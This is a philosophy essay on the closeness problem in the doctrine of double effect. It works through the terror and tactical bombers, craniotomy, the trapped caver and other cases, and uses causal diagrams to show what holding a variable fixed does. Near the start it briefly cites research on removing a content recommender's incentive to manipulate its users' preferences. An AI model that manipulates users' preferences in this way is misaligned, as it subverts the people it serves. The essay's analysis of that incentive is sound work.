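# The closeness problem in double effect and the choice of variables to hold fixed

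## Double effect and causal diagrams

According to the doctrine of double effect, a harm may be permissible as a foreseen side effect of an action that also has good effects, even though the same harm would be wrong as an intended end or means. Catholic moral theologians developed the doctrine, and secular philosophers now apply versions of it to war and medicine. It also appears by name in AI research, as the fifth article of a constitution for a "deontological agent" in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026).

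The doctrine of double effect requires a distinction between what an agent intends and what the agent merely foresees. This distinction is hard to draw because one can nearly always describe the agent as intending something just short of the harm, such as a crushed skull but not a death. Philosophers call this the closeness problem. Designers of artificial agents face a similar problem. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) want to remove a content recommender's incentive to manipulate its users' preferences, so they compute its objective as if its actions had no effect on those preferences. Which incentives this removes depends on exactly what the designers count as a preference. Causal diagrams can describe both problems in the same terms.

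### The four conditions

The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), gave a formulation that philosophers still quote. A person may perform an action with a foreseen good effect and a foreseen bad effect if four conditions hold together:

1. The action is in itself good, or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
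3. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The second condition depends heavily on what "intend" means. The doctrine is usually traced to Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, who wrote that an act of self-defence can have two effects, saving one's own life and killing the attacker, with only the first intended. In 1937 Vicente Alonso argued that Aquinas used "intend" only for ultimate ends. If so, a defender could choose the attacker's death as a means, and the passage would not contain the modern doctrine. Mangan disagreed, partly because Aquinas let public officials intend to kill, but only for the common good, so in that case at least "intend" covered a killing chosen as a means. Modern defenders assume the wider sense. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending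 the Doctrine of Double Effect*, defines intending something as choosing it as an end or as a means to one's end.

An agent can bring about a harm for its own sake, as a means to something else, or while merely foreseeing it. Double effect counts the harm as intended in the first two cases but not in the third. Regretting a harm does not change whether the agent intends it. In one of Moschella's examples, a spy kills his girlfriend because she has found out who he is. He intends her death even if he is heartbroken about it.

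### The two bombers

The standard example compares two pilots in a just war. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. The tactical bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the raid will kill the same number of civilians who live nearby. Many people think the first raid is wrong and the second may be permissible.

Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, traces the pair of bomber cases to a change in British orders in 1940. In June the authorities still forbade indiscriminate bombing, but by November they were telling Bomber Command to aim at the centre of a city. Moral theologians were already applying double effect to such raids during the war. Some writers have since called the second pilot "strategic" instead of "tactical".

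Jonathan Bennett's 1980 lectures *Morality and Consequences*, published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, did much to make the example standard, although he was a critic of the doctrine. In his version, each raid has the same probability of killing ten thousand people. Both pilots foresee the deaths, and neither wants them for their own sake. The pilots differ only in that the expectation of civilian deaths is part of the terror bomber's reason for flying but not part of the tactical bomber's. The terror bomber therefore fails Mangan's second and third conditions, which the tactical bomber meets.

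That does not yet show that the tactical bomber acts permissibly, because the fourth condition still applies. A harm can be unintended and still be impermissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor might only foresee the death, but nobody would excuse it on that ground. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require agents to look for less harmful options and to keep the foreseen harm as small as they can. For a bomber, that could mean accepting more danger to himself or warning the town. Proportionality also depends on more than the number of lives at stake. Moschella takes the case of a bystander who can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one. The numbers no longer seem to settle the matter if the one is the bystander's eight-year-old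 daughter and the five are escaped murderers.

Some intended harms are permissible. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life intends the loss of the leg. The doctrine applies only to harms that an agent may not use as means, and killing the innocent is the usual example.

Philosophers dispute whether the difference between the pilots matters morally. Bennett could not see that it did. Suppose you are the one civilian who will die. The tactical bomber argues down the politicians who oppose his raid, dodges the air defences and repairs his bomb-aiming equipment, all to stay on a course that leads to your death. The causal path eventually forks, with one branch leading to your death and the other to his goal, but until then he is as relentless as the terror bomber. Moschella answers that choosing something, even as a means, sets one's will on it, so that the agent has failed if it does not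 happen. The tactical bomber has not failed if you survive. I doubt this would persuade Bennett, since it rests on a natural-law theory of the will that a critic can reject. Di Nucci also reports testing experimentally for the intuition that the two raids differ and finding no evidence of it. But both sides accept that the path forks, and a causal diagram can show where.

### Variables, arrows and interventions

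A variable is a feature of a situation that can take two or more values. For example, a window can be broken or intact, and a gas flame can be off, low, medium or high. A causal diagram is a graph whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that "directly" is relative to the variables in the diagram, since adding a variable between two others may turn the arrow connecting them into a chain of two.

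For the bombers, give each variable the value 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not:

```
Terror bomber:    bombing → deaths → broken morale → victory

Tactical bomber:  bombing → factory destroyed → victory
                  bombing → deaths
```

Each arrow stands for the simplest possible rule, that the effect takes the value of its cause. Each pilot's utility, the quantity he tries to maximize, is 1 if his side wins and 0 if it does not. The deaths lie on the path to victory in the first diagram and on a side branch in the second, where they have no further effects. Bennett, who sketched a similar pair of structures, warned against describing this as a difference in how "directly" the pilots kill. The tactical bomber also kills directly, by dropping live bombs on people's heads. The two structures differ in what the deaths cause, but need not differ in how the deaths come about.

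An observer who recorded only bombing, deaths and victory could not detect this difference, because in both diagrams the three variables are either all 1 or all 0. Bennett noticed the odd consequence that the tactical bomber will be glad to hear that many civilians have died, since the news is evidence that his bombs hit the target rather than open country.

Telling the two raids apart requires an intervention, which sets a variable from outside so that its usual causes no longer determine it but its effects still follow. On the diagram, this means erasing the arrows that point into the variable and leaving the others alone. Suppose somebody moves every civilian out of range the night before the raid. The bombs fall as planned, but deaths are 0. In the terror bomber's diagram, morale holds and there is no victory, while in the tactical bomber's diagram, the factory still burns and his side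 wins. Now suppose instead that there is no raid and an epidemic kills the same people. This produces victory in the terror bomber's diagram but changes nothing about the war in the tactical bomber's.

### Holding deaths fixed

Holding a variable fixed is an intervention made only in the calculation, where an action is evaluated as if that variable had a set value whatever the action does to it. If a general ranks possible raids by computing how the war would go with civilian deaths held at 0, and then orders the best-ranked one, civilians still die. Farquhar and colleagues likewise argue that removing an artificial agent's incentive to influence something does not keep that thing constant, because the agent may still change it as a side effect.

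Here is each pilot's utility when deaths are held fixed:

| | Deaths at 0, no raid | Deaths at 0, raid | Deaths at 1, no raid | Deaths at 1, raid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terror bomber | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tactical bomber | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the terror bomber's row, holding deaths fixed screens off the action from the utility, so whether he carries out the raid no longer affects the utility. A terror bomber who evaluated his options this way would have no reason to take off. In the tactical bomber's row, the raid is worth exactly as much as before.

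In the diagrams, an open path is a chain of arrows from the action to the utility that does not pass through the held-fixed variable. The tactical bomber has an open path through the factory, but the terror bomber has none because his only route to victory runs through the deaths. When there is no open path, the held-fixed variable always screens off the action from the utility.

The reverse does not hold, because changing a cause may make no difference to an effect even when there is an open path between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case in which Suzy throws a rock at a window, and Billy would have thrown his if she had not. Her throw influences the window both directly and through Billy, and the two influences cancel, so the window breaks whether or not she throws. If Billy is held fixed at not throwing, the window breaks only if Suzy throws.

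The value at which a variable is held fixed can also matter. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, distinguishes holding a variable at some chosen level from holding it at the level it would have had without the action. In his example, a patient takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The drug does nothing if aspirin is held at zero, its untreated level, but works if aspirin is held at a positive dose. In the two bombing diagrams, both methods give the same answer about whether the raid matters. They would give different answers if losing the factory decided the war only when its workers died too. Holding deaths at 0, their value without a raid, would then screen off the bombing, while holding them at 1 would not.

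Reading a pilot's intentions off a diagram takes care, because utility here counts only victory. A tactical bomber who minded the deaths would also need an arrow from deaths to utility. A directed path to utility would then run through the deaths in his diagram too, even though they lower his utility. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, draw the trolley case this way. Saving the five adds 5 to the agent's utility, and the death of the one subtracts 1. The death is on a path to utility but is still a side effect, so they need a further, counterfactual test to mark it as unintended.

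The other reason comes from Di Nucci. Suppose both pilots believe that killing civilians and destroying the factory would each weaken the enemy, and both know that they cannot do either without the other. Then the same diagram, with two routes to victory, describes both pilots and doesn't show which route either has chosen. I think this is a real limit, because a diagram shows what leads to what, or what an agent believes leads to what, but not which plan the agent has chosen. The standard example avoids this problem by stipulating that the deaths in the tactical raid contribute nothing to victory, and the diagrams above include that stipulation.

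The diagrams also include the variable "deaths", though the raids don't require that choice. Someone could instead draw the terror raid with a variable for whether the civilians' bodies have stopped functioning, or for whether the enemy believes the civilians are dead, since the plan arguably needs no more than that. If that belief is what breaks morale, and the bombs can produce it by a route that does not pass through "deaths", then the bombs can still break morale when deaths are held at 0, and the terror bomber still has a reason to fly. How does the verdict change, if at all, when "deaths" is replaced with a slightly different variable and the raid itself stays the same?

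## The cases that raise the closeness problem

A slightly different description of what the bomber needs can turn the deaths from a means into a side effect, although he flies the same raid and kills the same people. Critics of double effect have built an argument on this:

1. What an agent intends depends on what explains the action, namely the agent's ends and whatever the agent takes to be necessary for them.
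2. In nearly every case where someone seems to use a harm as a means, something just short of the harm is enough to explain the action.
3. So the agent foresees the harm but does not intend it.
4. Yet the action seems wrong, and wrong for the very reason that the doctrine's defenders wanted it to supply.

The first premise in Bennett's *Morality and Consequences* (1980), taken from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention*, is that your intentions depend on which of your beliefs give your reasons for acting. Bennett adds that if a result has two components, you intend the whole only if you intend both, so an account of someone's intention should leave out any component that doesn't help explain why they acted. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, calls the resulting view the narrow conception of an intended means.

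Some defenders of the doctrine also hold the narrow conception. Moschella applies it to a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. The soldier's means is to muffle the blast and absorb the shrapnel with his body. His death is almost certainly inseparable from this, but he doesn't need his death as a means, so he doesn't intend it. Defenders have good reason to want this result, since otherwise the soldier's act would look like suicide.

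The second premise rests on cases, which differ in how the harm relates to what the agent needs. The harm may follow from what the agent needs with near certainty, include it as a part, share a cause with it, or be the same event.

### The cave and the two operations

*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot 1967) retells a story that philosophers already knew. A fat man leading a party of cavers out of a cave gets stuck in its mouth, trapping the others behind him. Floodwater is rising, and the party has a stick of dynamite. In one version the man's head is inside the cave and he will drown with the rest, while in the other he will eventually be rescued. Foot imagines the cavers blowing him up and then pleading that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces", or only to blast him out of the cave.

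The second plea is narrower than the first. The cavers need the man's body out of the exit, but they don't need it in pieces. On this description, the dismemberment and the death are both near-certain side effects of clearing the exit. Foot thought the plea ridiculous and said that users of the doctrine would rightly reject it. She also saw that they would struggle to say why, because they would need a criterion for how close an effect must be to our aim to count as part of it.

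Foot was responding to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who had made the same argument about a real operation. In a craniotomy, a surgeon crushes the skull of a fetus during labour because the mother will otherwise die. Catholic moralists traditionally condemned this as intentional killing. Hart objected that the death is not strictly a means to saving the mother, because the surgeon only needs to make the head smaller and the death is a side effect.

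The same moralists permitted a surgeon to remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb. In Bennett's version, leaving the womb in place for two more months might make the fetus viable, but the mother would then have no chance of surviving. This surgeon needs to remove the womb but, again, does not need the fetus to die. Bennett argues that both surgeons kill and neither need intend the death. A rule against intentional killing therefore condemns neither operation, and a rule against all killing condemns both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have also argued that both surgeons regretfully intend the death as part of their means.

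The first surgeon has to do something to the fetus, while the second would operate in the same way if the womb were empty. But this difference does not show that the first surgeon intends a death, which the doctrine's second condition forbids.

The fourth premise is weak here. Many people think a craniotomy is permissible when the mother would otherwise die, so it won't trouble them that the surgeon doesn't intend the fetus's death. Bennett readily accepted that conclusion, and thought that anyone who wanted to condemn the operation should find another reason. To argue against the doctrine, he needed an example in which almost nobody would accept acquitting the agent.

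### Civilians who need only seem dead

Jonathan Bennett argued that the terror bomber's plan requires only that the civilians' bodies be "inoperative" long enough for people to believe they are dead, and that the belief last until it has hastened the end of the war. If the civilians somehow revived once peace came, the raid would have worked just as well. The bomber knows that they will stay dead, but he intends only the temporary part of that condition, not its permanence.

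Bennett reached this example by way of a harmless one. A politician breaks up a trade union so that it cannot call a strike in December. He is sure that a union broken up for a month will never recover, but he would do the same if he expected it to recover in January. It seems right to say that he intends the union to be broken up for a month and merely foresees that the damage will be permanent. By the same reasoning, an arsonist intends a building to be in cinders only until the insurance company pays. The reasoning is sensible when applied to the union but absurd when applied to the civilians, and Bennett concluded that it reduces the idea of intending something as a means to absurdity.

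Bennett looked for ways to keep the first answer without the second. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had suggested that an agent who has never separated two results in thought cannot intend one without the other. Bennett replied that separating them is easy, since the arsonist need only imagine events running backwards, like a reversed film, once the cheque has arrived. Harman's suggestion also oddly implies that a bomber could stop intending deaths by imagining the dead coming back to life.

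The bomber's certainty that the deaths will be permanent does not show that he intends the permanence. The tactical bomber is just as certain about the people near the factory, so inferring intention from certainty would abolish the distinction that the doctrine needs. Bennett also answered the objection that each person's becoming dead is a single event, over by a minute past noon. He argued that nobody can intend a particular event that has not yet happened, only an event of some kind, and that the bomber's purpose requires an event that dismantles bodies but does not require that event to be a death. Refusing to divide "forever" into "for a while" and "thereafter" when describing intentions would imply that the bomber intends the permanence, but it would also imply that the politician intended to destroy the union for good.

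### Killing as the way to make people look dead

Later writers usually give the example in a simpler form, in which the bomber needs the civilians only to look dead. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, argues that this bomber still intends to kill them. The appearance of slaughter may be enough to demoralize the enemy, but the bomber needs some way to produce it. He could in principle have used holograms or mind-altering drugs, but he chose to kill people. The killing is his means to the appearance, and the appearance is his means to surrender, so he intends both. Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, gives the same answer and adds that the only bomber with an excuse is one who believed she was dropping knockout gas.

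McMahan describes a variation that may seem to refute this, in which the civilians hide in deep shelters and their government doesn't find out until after it has surrendered. The terror bomber gets what he wanted although nobody has died. But he could still have planned to kill and then won by luck, since people can get what they wanted even when part of their plan fails. In an example that Pruss uses for another purpose, someone who means to eat a bologna sandwich eats a salami one by mistake and still feeds himself.

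The answer is less effective against what Bennett actually wrote. Killing people makes them look dead because it leaves their bodies broken and still. The fact that they will never move again adds nothing to that appearance. Bennett can therefore grant that the bomber intends whatever produces the appearance of death and still deny that this includes permanent death.

This also bears on whether the cases belong together. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, treat the fat man, the craniotomy and the seeming deaths as parallel problems. Delaney disagrees, because killing is useful to the bomber but not to the cavers or the surgeon. Delaney is right if the bomber needs only an appearance, but the cases are parallel if the question is whether he needs the permanence that makes the condition death.

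McMahan raises a different difficulty, which concerns self-defence. Suppose your only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas want to say that you can fire it intending to stop him but not to kill him, even though you know he will die, and McMahan finds this plausible. But if killing is the bomber's means of making people look dead, it is hard to see why killing isn't your means of stopping the attacker. A defender of double effect who condemns the bomber on these grounds may therefore have to give up the doctrine's oldest application, the justification of killing in self-defence.

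### The enemy who sees only screens

In comments on Delaney's doctoral dissertation, Mark Johnston described a case to which Delaney's answer does not apply. An enemy commander in an impregnable fortress can see the outside world only through video screens, which show only whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets. He will surrender if he sees that they have, so the attackers detonate nuclear weapons over small civilian targets. Delaney (2015) reports in *The Doctrine of Double Effect* that David Lewis independently devised much the same case, and that neither Johnston nor Lewis published on it.

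The attackers need only the detonations and the signal on the screens. They do not need the deaths, which this time do not even help to produce an appearance, since nobody in the fortress sees a body. If every resident had slipped away the night before, the screens would have shown the same thing and the commander would have surrendered at the same moment. The attackers therefore produce the signal by exploding the bomb, not by killing the residents, and the deaths are a further effect of the explosion.

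The signal and the deaths have a common cause, as the factory's destruction and the deaths do in the tactical raid. The deaths contribute equally little to victory in both cases. Yet most people would group Johnston's attackers with the terror bomber, and Delaney agrees that the doctrine should condemn them. A defender of the doctrine who wants to condemn them but excuse the tactical bomber cannot appeal to what the deaths cause.

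A defender of the doctrine might cite two other differences. First, the attackers could perhaps have warned the residents, since an empty town would have served them equally well. The requirement to minimize foreseen harm would then condemn them without appeal to the theory of intention, so to test the doctrine, the case has to stipulate that no warning was possible. Second, the attackers choose a place because civilians live there, while the tactical bomber chooses a place because it contains a factory. This difference in targeting may well matter morally, but it does not make the deaths any more useful to the attackers.

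Delaney later added a case that separates what the agent aims at from what is useful to him even more sharply. A commando in a dark room must shoot out a trip switch, and he knows that it lies directly behind a hostage's heart. He listens for the heartbeat, aims at it, and fires through the hostage into the switch. He uses the heartbeat to locate his target, but the hostage's death is of no use to him. Delaney asks whether the commando intends to kill the hostage and leaves the question open.

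### The first mammal in the zoo

In the cases so far, there is a gap between what the agent needs and the harm. The harm comes a moment later, lasts longer than the agent needs, or lies on a separate causal branch. Pruss describes a case with no such gap. A magnate who always tells the truth promises to give billions to famine relief, saving a million lives, if you follow his instructions exactly. You must buy a gun, sneak into his zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see. The first mammal you see is the zookeeper, and you shoot him.

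You intended the death of the first mammal you saw. Only the fact that this mammal was a human being falls outside your intention. The mammal's death and the zookeeper's death are the same event, so that fact is not a further event.

Foot's answer to cases like this was that we may want an event under one description and not under another, but we can't treat the descriptions as two events, only one of which we aim at. The usual response is that intentions attach to descriptions. In Pruss's example, Marcus kills Cicero so that Tully will have less competition as a writer, unaware that Cicero is Tully. His act makes sense only if he intends Cicero's death and not Tully's. McMahan similarly points out that a bomber can intend to bomb some civilians without intending to bomb his cousins, if he doesn't know that his cousins are among them.

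Both of these agents are ignorant, however, while the person in the zoo knows that the zookeeper is human. Pruss answers this with the first premise of the argument, that new knowledge changes what you intend only if it helps explain what you do. In the zoo, you shot the zookeeper because he was the first mammal you saw, and you aimed at the heart because that kills mammals. His being human explained neither choice. Someone might object, following Aristotle, that being human is more fundamental than being a mammal, so one kills this mammal only by killing a human. Pruss replies that this doesn't determine what you intended, since a person who mistook the zookeeper for some other animal could have killed him without intending to kill a human.

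The argument therefore depends on the claim that knowledge that explains nothing does not change an intention. Without that claim, the natural conclusion is that you knowingly shot a man and meant to.

Pruss gives a reason for caution about all such cases. To refute the doctrine, an example must involve a harm that the agent does not intend and an act that is wrong because of that harm. But the more clearly the act seems wrong, the more it tends to sound like sophistry to say that the agent didn't intend the harm. And the more convinced we are that the harm was unintended, the more acceptable the act tends to seem.

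The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Joshua Knobe's finding that people are more willing to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapprove of the result. If a person diverts a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower, for example, it is tempting to say that the person intended the workman's death. This is much less tempting when the diversion saves five people, although in both cases the death does nothing to help achieve the person's goal.

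A critic therefore needs an argument about intention that doesn't depend on already judging the act wrong. Pruss thinks the explanatory account provides one, at least against the doctrine in its classical form, because we can use it to determine what the shooter intended without referring to right and wrong. He then changes the doctrine instead of defending its traditional wording.

### Two objections under one name

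Lee (2025) argues in *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* that philosophers have formulated the closeness objection in various ways and paid too little attention to the differences. Lee thinks the strongest version may be a dilemma that combines two existing formulations, and that nobody has yet solved it.

Stuchlik (2021) sets out to answer the objection in *The Closeness Problem*, and begins with the claim that the doctrine permits too much, because intentions are so fine-grained that an agent almost never has to intend harm. McMahan also concludes that the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive", because an end very rarely strictly requires a person's death. A defender of the doctrine could accept these results and say that the terror bomber does not intend to kill. Bennett wrote that he would be charmed and astonished if any of the moralists he was criticizing did so.

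The other claim is that no criterion of closeness is principled. The critic lets the defender say that some harms are too close to the means to count as side effects, then asks for the rule that identifies them. For Foot, the problem was where to draw the line. Bennett thought it was harder to explain what "too close" means at all, and why closeness in that sense should matter morally.

Judgments of closeness can also be circular. Delaney, drawing on the philosopher Alison McIntyre, warns against "backsolving", which means deciding first which acts are wrong and then sorting their effects into intended and foreseen to fit. If a death counts as too close because the act seems wrong, its closeness can't explain why the act is wrong.

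The two claims need different defences. Anscombe dismissed worries about borderline cases by saying that twilight does not stop anyone from telling day from night. That is a fair reply to the complaint that "too close" is vague, but it does not help with the terror bomber, because he is supposed to be a clear case and the narrow conception misclassifies him.

Together, these cases force a defender of double effect to risk one of two mistakes. On a narrow account of intention, the terror bomber, the cavers and Johnston's attackers don't intend the deaths they cause. A wider account may imply that people the doctrine is supposed to protect, such as the tactical bomber and the soldier on the grenade, intend deaths too. In 2006 Delaney proposed that some effects are so tightly linked to an agent's means that a rational agent cannot intend the means without intending them too, and he used this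 to argue that Johnston's attackers intended the deaths. By 2015 he had given up the proposal. As he then understood it, the attackers intended the deaths because they detonated the weapons even though the deaths were a strong reason not to. The tactical bomber has the same strong reason not to bomb the factory, so by that standard he intends the deaths as well.

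## Attempts to say when a harm is too close to be unintended

A criterion of closeness has to sort four standard cases. Traditional defenders of double effect hold that the craniotomy surgeon and the terror bomber intend the deaths they cause, while the tactical bomber and the surgeon who removes a cancerous womb merely foresee them. The terror bomber is a hard case because, in Bennett's version, he needs the civilians' bodies to be inoperative only until the war is over. The table shows which of these agents would intend the deaths under each proposed criterion.

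| An agent who intends the means also intends a harm if… | Craniotomy | Hysterectomy | Terror bomber | Tactical bomber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| using the means and causing the harm are one act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the means logically entails the harm | No | No | No | No |
| the means makes the harm causally inevitable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| nobody can imagine how to get the means without the harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
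| the means constitutes the harm | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| the agent weighed the harm and chose the plan anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the harm feels too close to the means to separate | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Three of these criteria give the answers that defenders of double effect want. They depend on what people can imagine, on whether one state of affairs constitutes another, and on whether two effects feel close, but nobody has defined any of these exactly.

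### One act, one event

The legal philosopher Charles Fried rejected the claim that one can intend to stab or crush a man without intending to harm him, because "all of these things just are harming him". Bennett considered two meanings of "are" here. It might express a link between concepts, as when we say that suing someone is using the procedures of the law. But the concept of crushing does not include the concept of harming. Or it might mean that this particular crushing is the same act as this particular harming. Anscombe and the philosopher Donald Davidson held a view of this kind, on which a surgeon who kills by crushing performs one act that fits two descriptions.

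Bennett found that view tenable but denied that it settles what anyone intends. If a man kills his wife by pulling a trigger, then on that view his pulling the trigger was his killing her. He intended to pull the trigger, but he may not have intended to kill her.

Fried could reply that this man may not have known what the trigger would do, and limit the rule to identities the agent knows about. The rule would still count too many harms as intended. FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, points out that someone who turns a runaway trolley away from a crowd and onto a side track also kills the person on that track by turning it. If she knows that turning the trolley is killing him, the rule implies that she intends his death. It likewise implies that the tactical bomber intends the deaths he knowingly causes by dropping his bombs.

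A defender might therefore look at events instead of acts, and forbid bringing about any event identical with a forbidden one. Bennett dismissed this idea with a dilemma about how finely to divide what happens into events. He described two extremes in his lectures. On the view he associated with W. V. Quine, a stretch of space and time contains a single event, however many descriptions fit it. On Jaegwon Kim's view, events are more like facts, and nearly every new description picks out a new event.

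Pruss sets out a dilemma. If events are coarse, the exploding of the bombs is the same event as the killing of the civilians. The tactical bomber intends the bombs to explode, so he intends the killing, just as the terror bomber does. If events are fine, so that descriptions with different meanings always pick out different events, the terror bomber can say that he did not aim at the deaths of the civilians, only at the deaths of the civilians as a means to ending the war. Neither pilot then counts as intending the deaths.

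Bennett wanted an intermediate account that allowed several events in one place and time, but not infinitely many. He thought Davidson had hoped for one and never found it. Bennett returned to the problem in *The Act Itself* (1995). According to *Niebezpieczne związki* (Chyrowicz 2023), a Polish survey of the closeness debate, he considered distinguishing events by their time and place. This separates the removal of a womb from the death of the fetus. But a fraction of a second may also separate the crushing of a skull from a death, and if intervals that short count, the same method can divide what the terror bomber does into separate events.

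Pruss replies that double effect need not condemn the tactical bomber even if events are counted coarsely. The explosion causes the deaths, and a cause is never identical with its effect. Bennett's argument seems to work because "the killing of the civilians" is ambiguous. If the killing includes the deaths, it is a larger event than the explosion, because an explosion does not include the state of the civilians' bodies. If the killing is merely whatever causes the deaths, the tactical bomber does intend it, but it is not evil in itself. Almost anything can cause a death in the right circumstances, including drinking a cup of water or writing a letter of recommendation.

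Pruss denies that you are responsible for everything that follows logically from what you bring about. Every report of something you have done entails that 2 + 2 = 4, but you did not bring that about. He would therefore reject the objection that if you bring about the cause of a death, you also bring it about that there is a death, because the second follows logically from the first.

The answer works for the tactical bomber, but it seems to help the craniotomy surgeon just as much, since crushing the skull also causes the death and so cannot be identical with it.

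### What the agent accomplished

Pruss does not use his answer to defend the usual doctrine, because he thinks it rests on the wrong question. Under his replacement, an action is intrinsically wrong on account of a basic evil, meaning something bad in itself, if and only if the agent accomplishes that evil in the action. Accomplishments are the particular things in the world that fulfil some part of the agent's plan. Unlike an intention, which depends on how the agent describes its object, an accomplishment is the same thing under every description. When Marcus kills Cicero, he accomplishes the death of Tully whether or not he knows that Cicero is Tully.

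This account handles the case of the man who shoots the first mammal he sees in the zoo. He planned the death of a mammal, and the death that carried out his plan was the zookeeper's, so he accomplished the death of a human being. The account also handles Bennett's terror bomber better than any theory of intention does. Bennett argued that the bomber intends a dismantling of bodies and not a dying, but he conceded that the dismantling the bomber produces will be a dying. If the dismantling and the dying are one event, the bomber has accomplished the deaths.

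The tactical bomber accomplishes an explosion and the loss of a factory, and the deaths are a further effect. The fetus's death is likewise a further effect when a surgeon removes the womb. The craniotomy is less clear because, although the surgeon accomplishes the crushing of the skull and not the death, Pruss allows that some causes of death, such as decapitation, are evil in themselves, and crushing a skull may well be another.

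For the remaining cases, Pruss adds the principle that it is typically wrong to accomplish a grave danger to an innocent person who has not consented. If you throw a bystander in front of a trolley, your plan includes the impact on his body, which is itself the danger, whereas if you divert the trolley onto him, you accomplish only that the trolley takes a certain track. The soldier on the grenade endangers only himself, so the principle does not apply to him.

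The proposal has some drawbacks. A chief executive who tells a subordinate to win a contract by any means necessary accomplishes the bombing of a competitor's office if the subordinate wins it that way, even if the executive never expected a bombing. Pruss accepts this and says that blame is separate from wrongness. He also needs an extra rule that it is wrong to try to do something if accomplishing it would be wrong, since a would-be murderer who misses accomplishes no death.

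A more serious difficulty is that Pruss has no finished account of when two accomplishments are the same. He is confident only that accomplishments are individuated more coarsely than propositions, because otherwise the principle would justify almost everything. So he still faces the problem of granularity, now about accomplishments rather than events, and has shown only that one supposedly fatal coarse reading is harmless.

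### Logical and causal necessity

Perhaps a harm is too close to be unintended when it is tied firmly enough to the means. The strictest version requires logical entailment, so that if you intend one state of affairs and see that it entails another, you intend both. Chyrowicz describes Bennett's reason for rejecting this in 1995. Someone who intends to crush a skull must intend to change its shape, but crushing a skull does not logically entail killing anyone, because God could restore the head afterwards, and in some possible world crushing might be the first step in a therapy. On this test, none of the four agents would intend a death.

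The entailment test also counts too much as intended in other cases, since people do not intend everything they know follows from what they intend. In a standard example, you go to the dentist for a filling, knowing that it will hurt, but do not intend the pain. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that a person can intend one thing without intending another that they know is equivalent. Their patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. He accepts the treatment intending to have a 50% chance of saving his teeth, but he does not intend to have a 50% chance of losing them, though he knows that the two are equivalent.

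They also explain an earlier theory that shows how much can depend on granularity. It represents an agent's decision problem as a partition, which divides all the possible situations into cells that do not overlap. Each cell is a complete answer to the question of what to do. On the simplest version, the agent intends a proposition if it meets two conditions:

1. The proposition is true in every situation in which the agent's intention is satisfied.
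2. The situations in which it is true make up one or more whole cells.

Suppose that the craniotomy surgeon's partition has just two cells, "skull crushed" and "skull not crushed". If the model includes a situation in which the skull is crushed and the child lives, "the child dies" is not true in every situation in the first cell, so the surgeon does not intend it. If the model instead excludes that situation as impossible, along with every situation in which the child dies with its skull intact, then "the skull is crushed" and "the child dies" are true in exactly the same situations, so the surgeon intends both. The surgeon is the same in both cases, and only the combinations the model allows have changed. Rules for admitting variables into causal models must also determine which combinations are possible.

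Khaitovich and Özgün avoid this result by distinguishing propositions that are true in the same situations. They argue that people intend only what they believe they control. A citizen who pays her taxes may know that the monarch will spend the money on ceremonies, but she controls only the payment. They still think that an agent who intends one proposition should count as intending another when she controls both and understands the connection.

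Whether this proposal makes the death the surgeon causes too close to be unintended depends on what "control" means. If agents control whatever their actions would explain, the surgeon controls the death, but the tactical bomber also controls the deaths near the factory. If agents control only what they could prevent while still using their means, which fits the taxpayer case better, the surgeon does not control the death. But neither does the terror bomber control the deaths he causes, because he cannot dismantle people's bodies and keep them alive.

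Causal necessity is a looser tie than entailment, but it covers all four cases, including the hysterectomy and the tactical raid.

In 1995 Bennett suggested, without much enthusiasm, a test that falls between these two. We can easily imagine bombs accurate enough to spare the neighbours, or a way of bringing a fetus to term outside the womb. But saving a child whose head has been crushed, or a person burnt to a cinder, is what "the plain man would call inconceivable". The test gives all four answers that defenders want. Delaney objects that it is hard to apply to new cases. If a weapons store lies under a school, we can imagine the children surviving the bombs, but he thinks a pilot who aims at the children to locate the store clearly intends to kill them. Chyrowicz adds that what one plain man finds inconceivable, another may find easy to understand. The test also has the odd implication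 that progress in surgery, or even in science fiction, can change what a surgeon intended.

### Constitution

FitzPatrick offers the most developed criterion. On this account, an agent who intends the means cannot merely foresee the harm if the relation between the two is natural, known to the agent, and constitutive rather than merely causal. The dynamite in the cave causes the man to be blown to bits, and his being blown to bits constitutes his being killed rather than causing it. FitzPatrick compares this to aiming at a spot on a target, which is already a way of aiming at the target.

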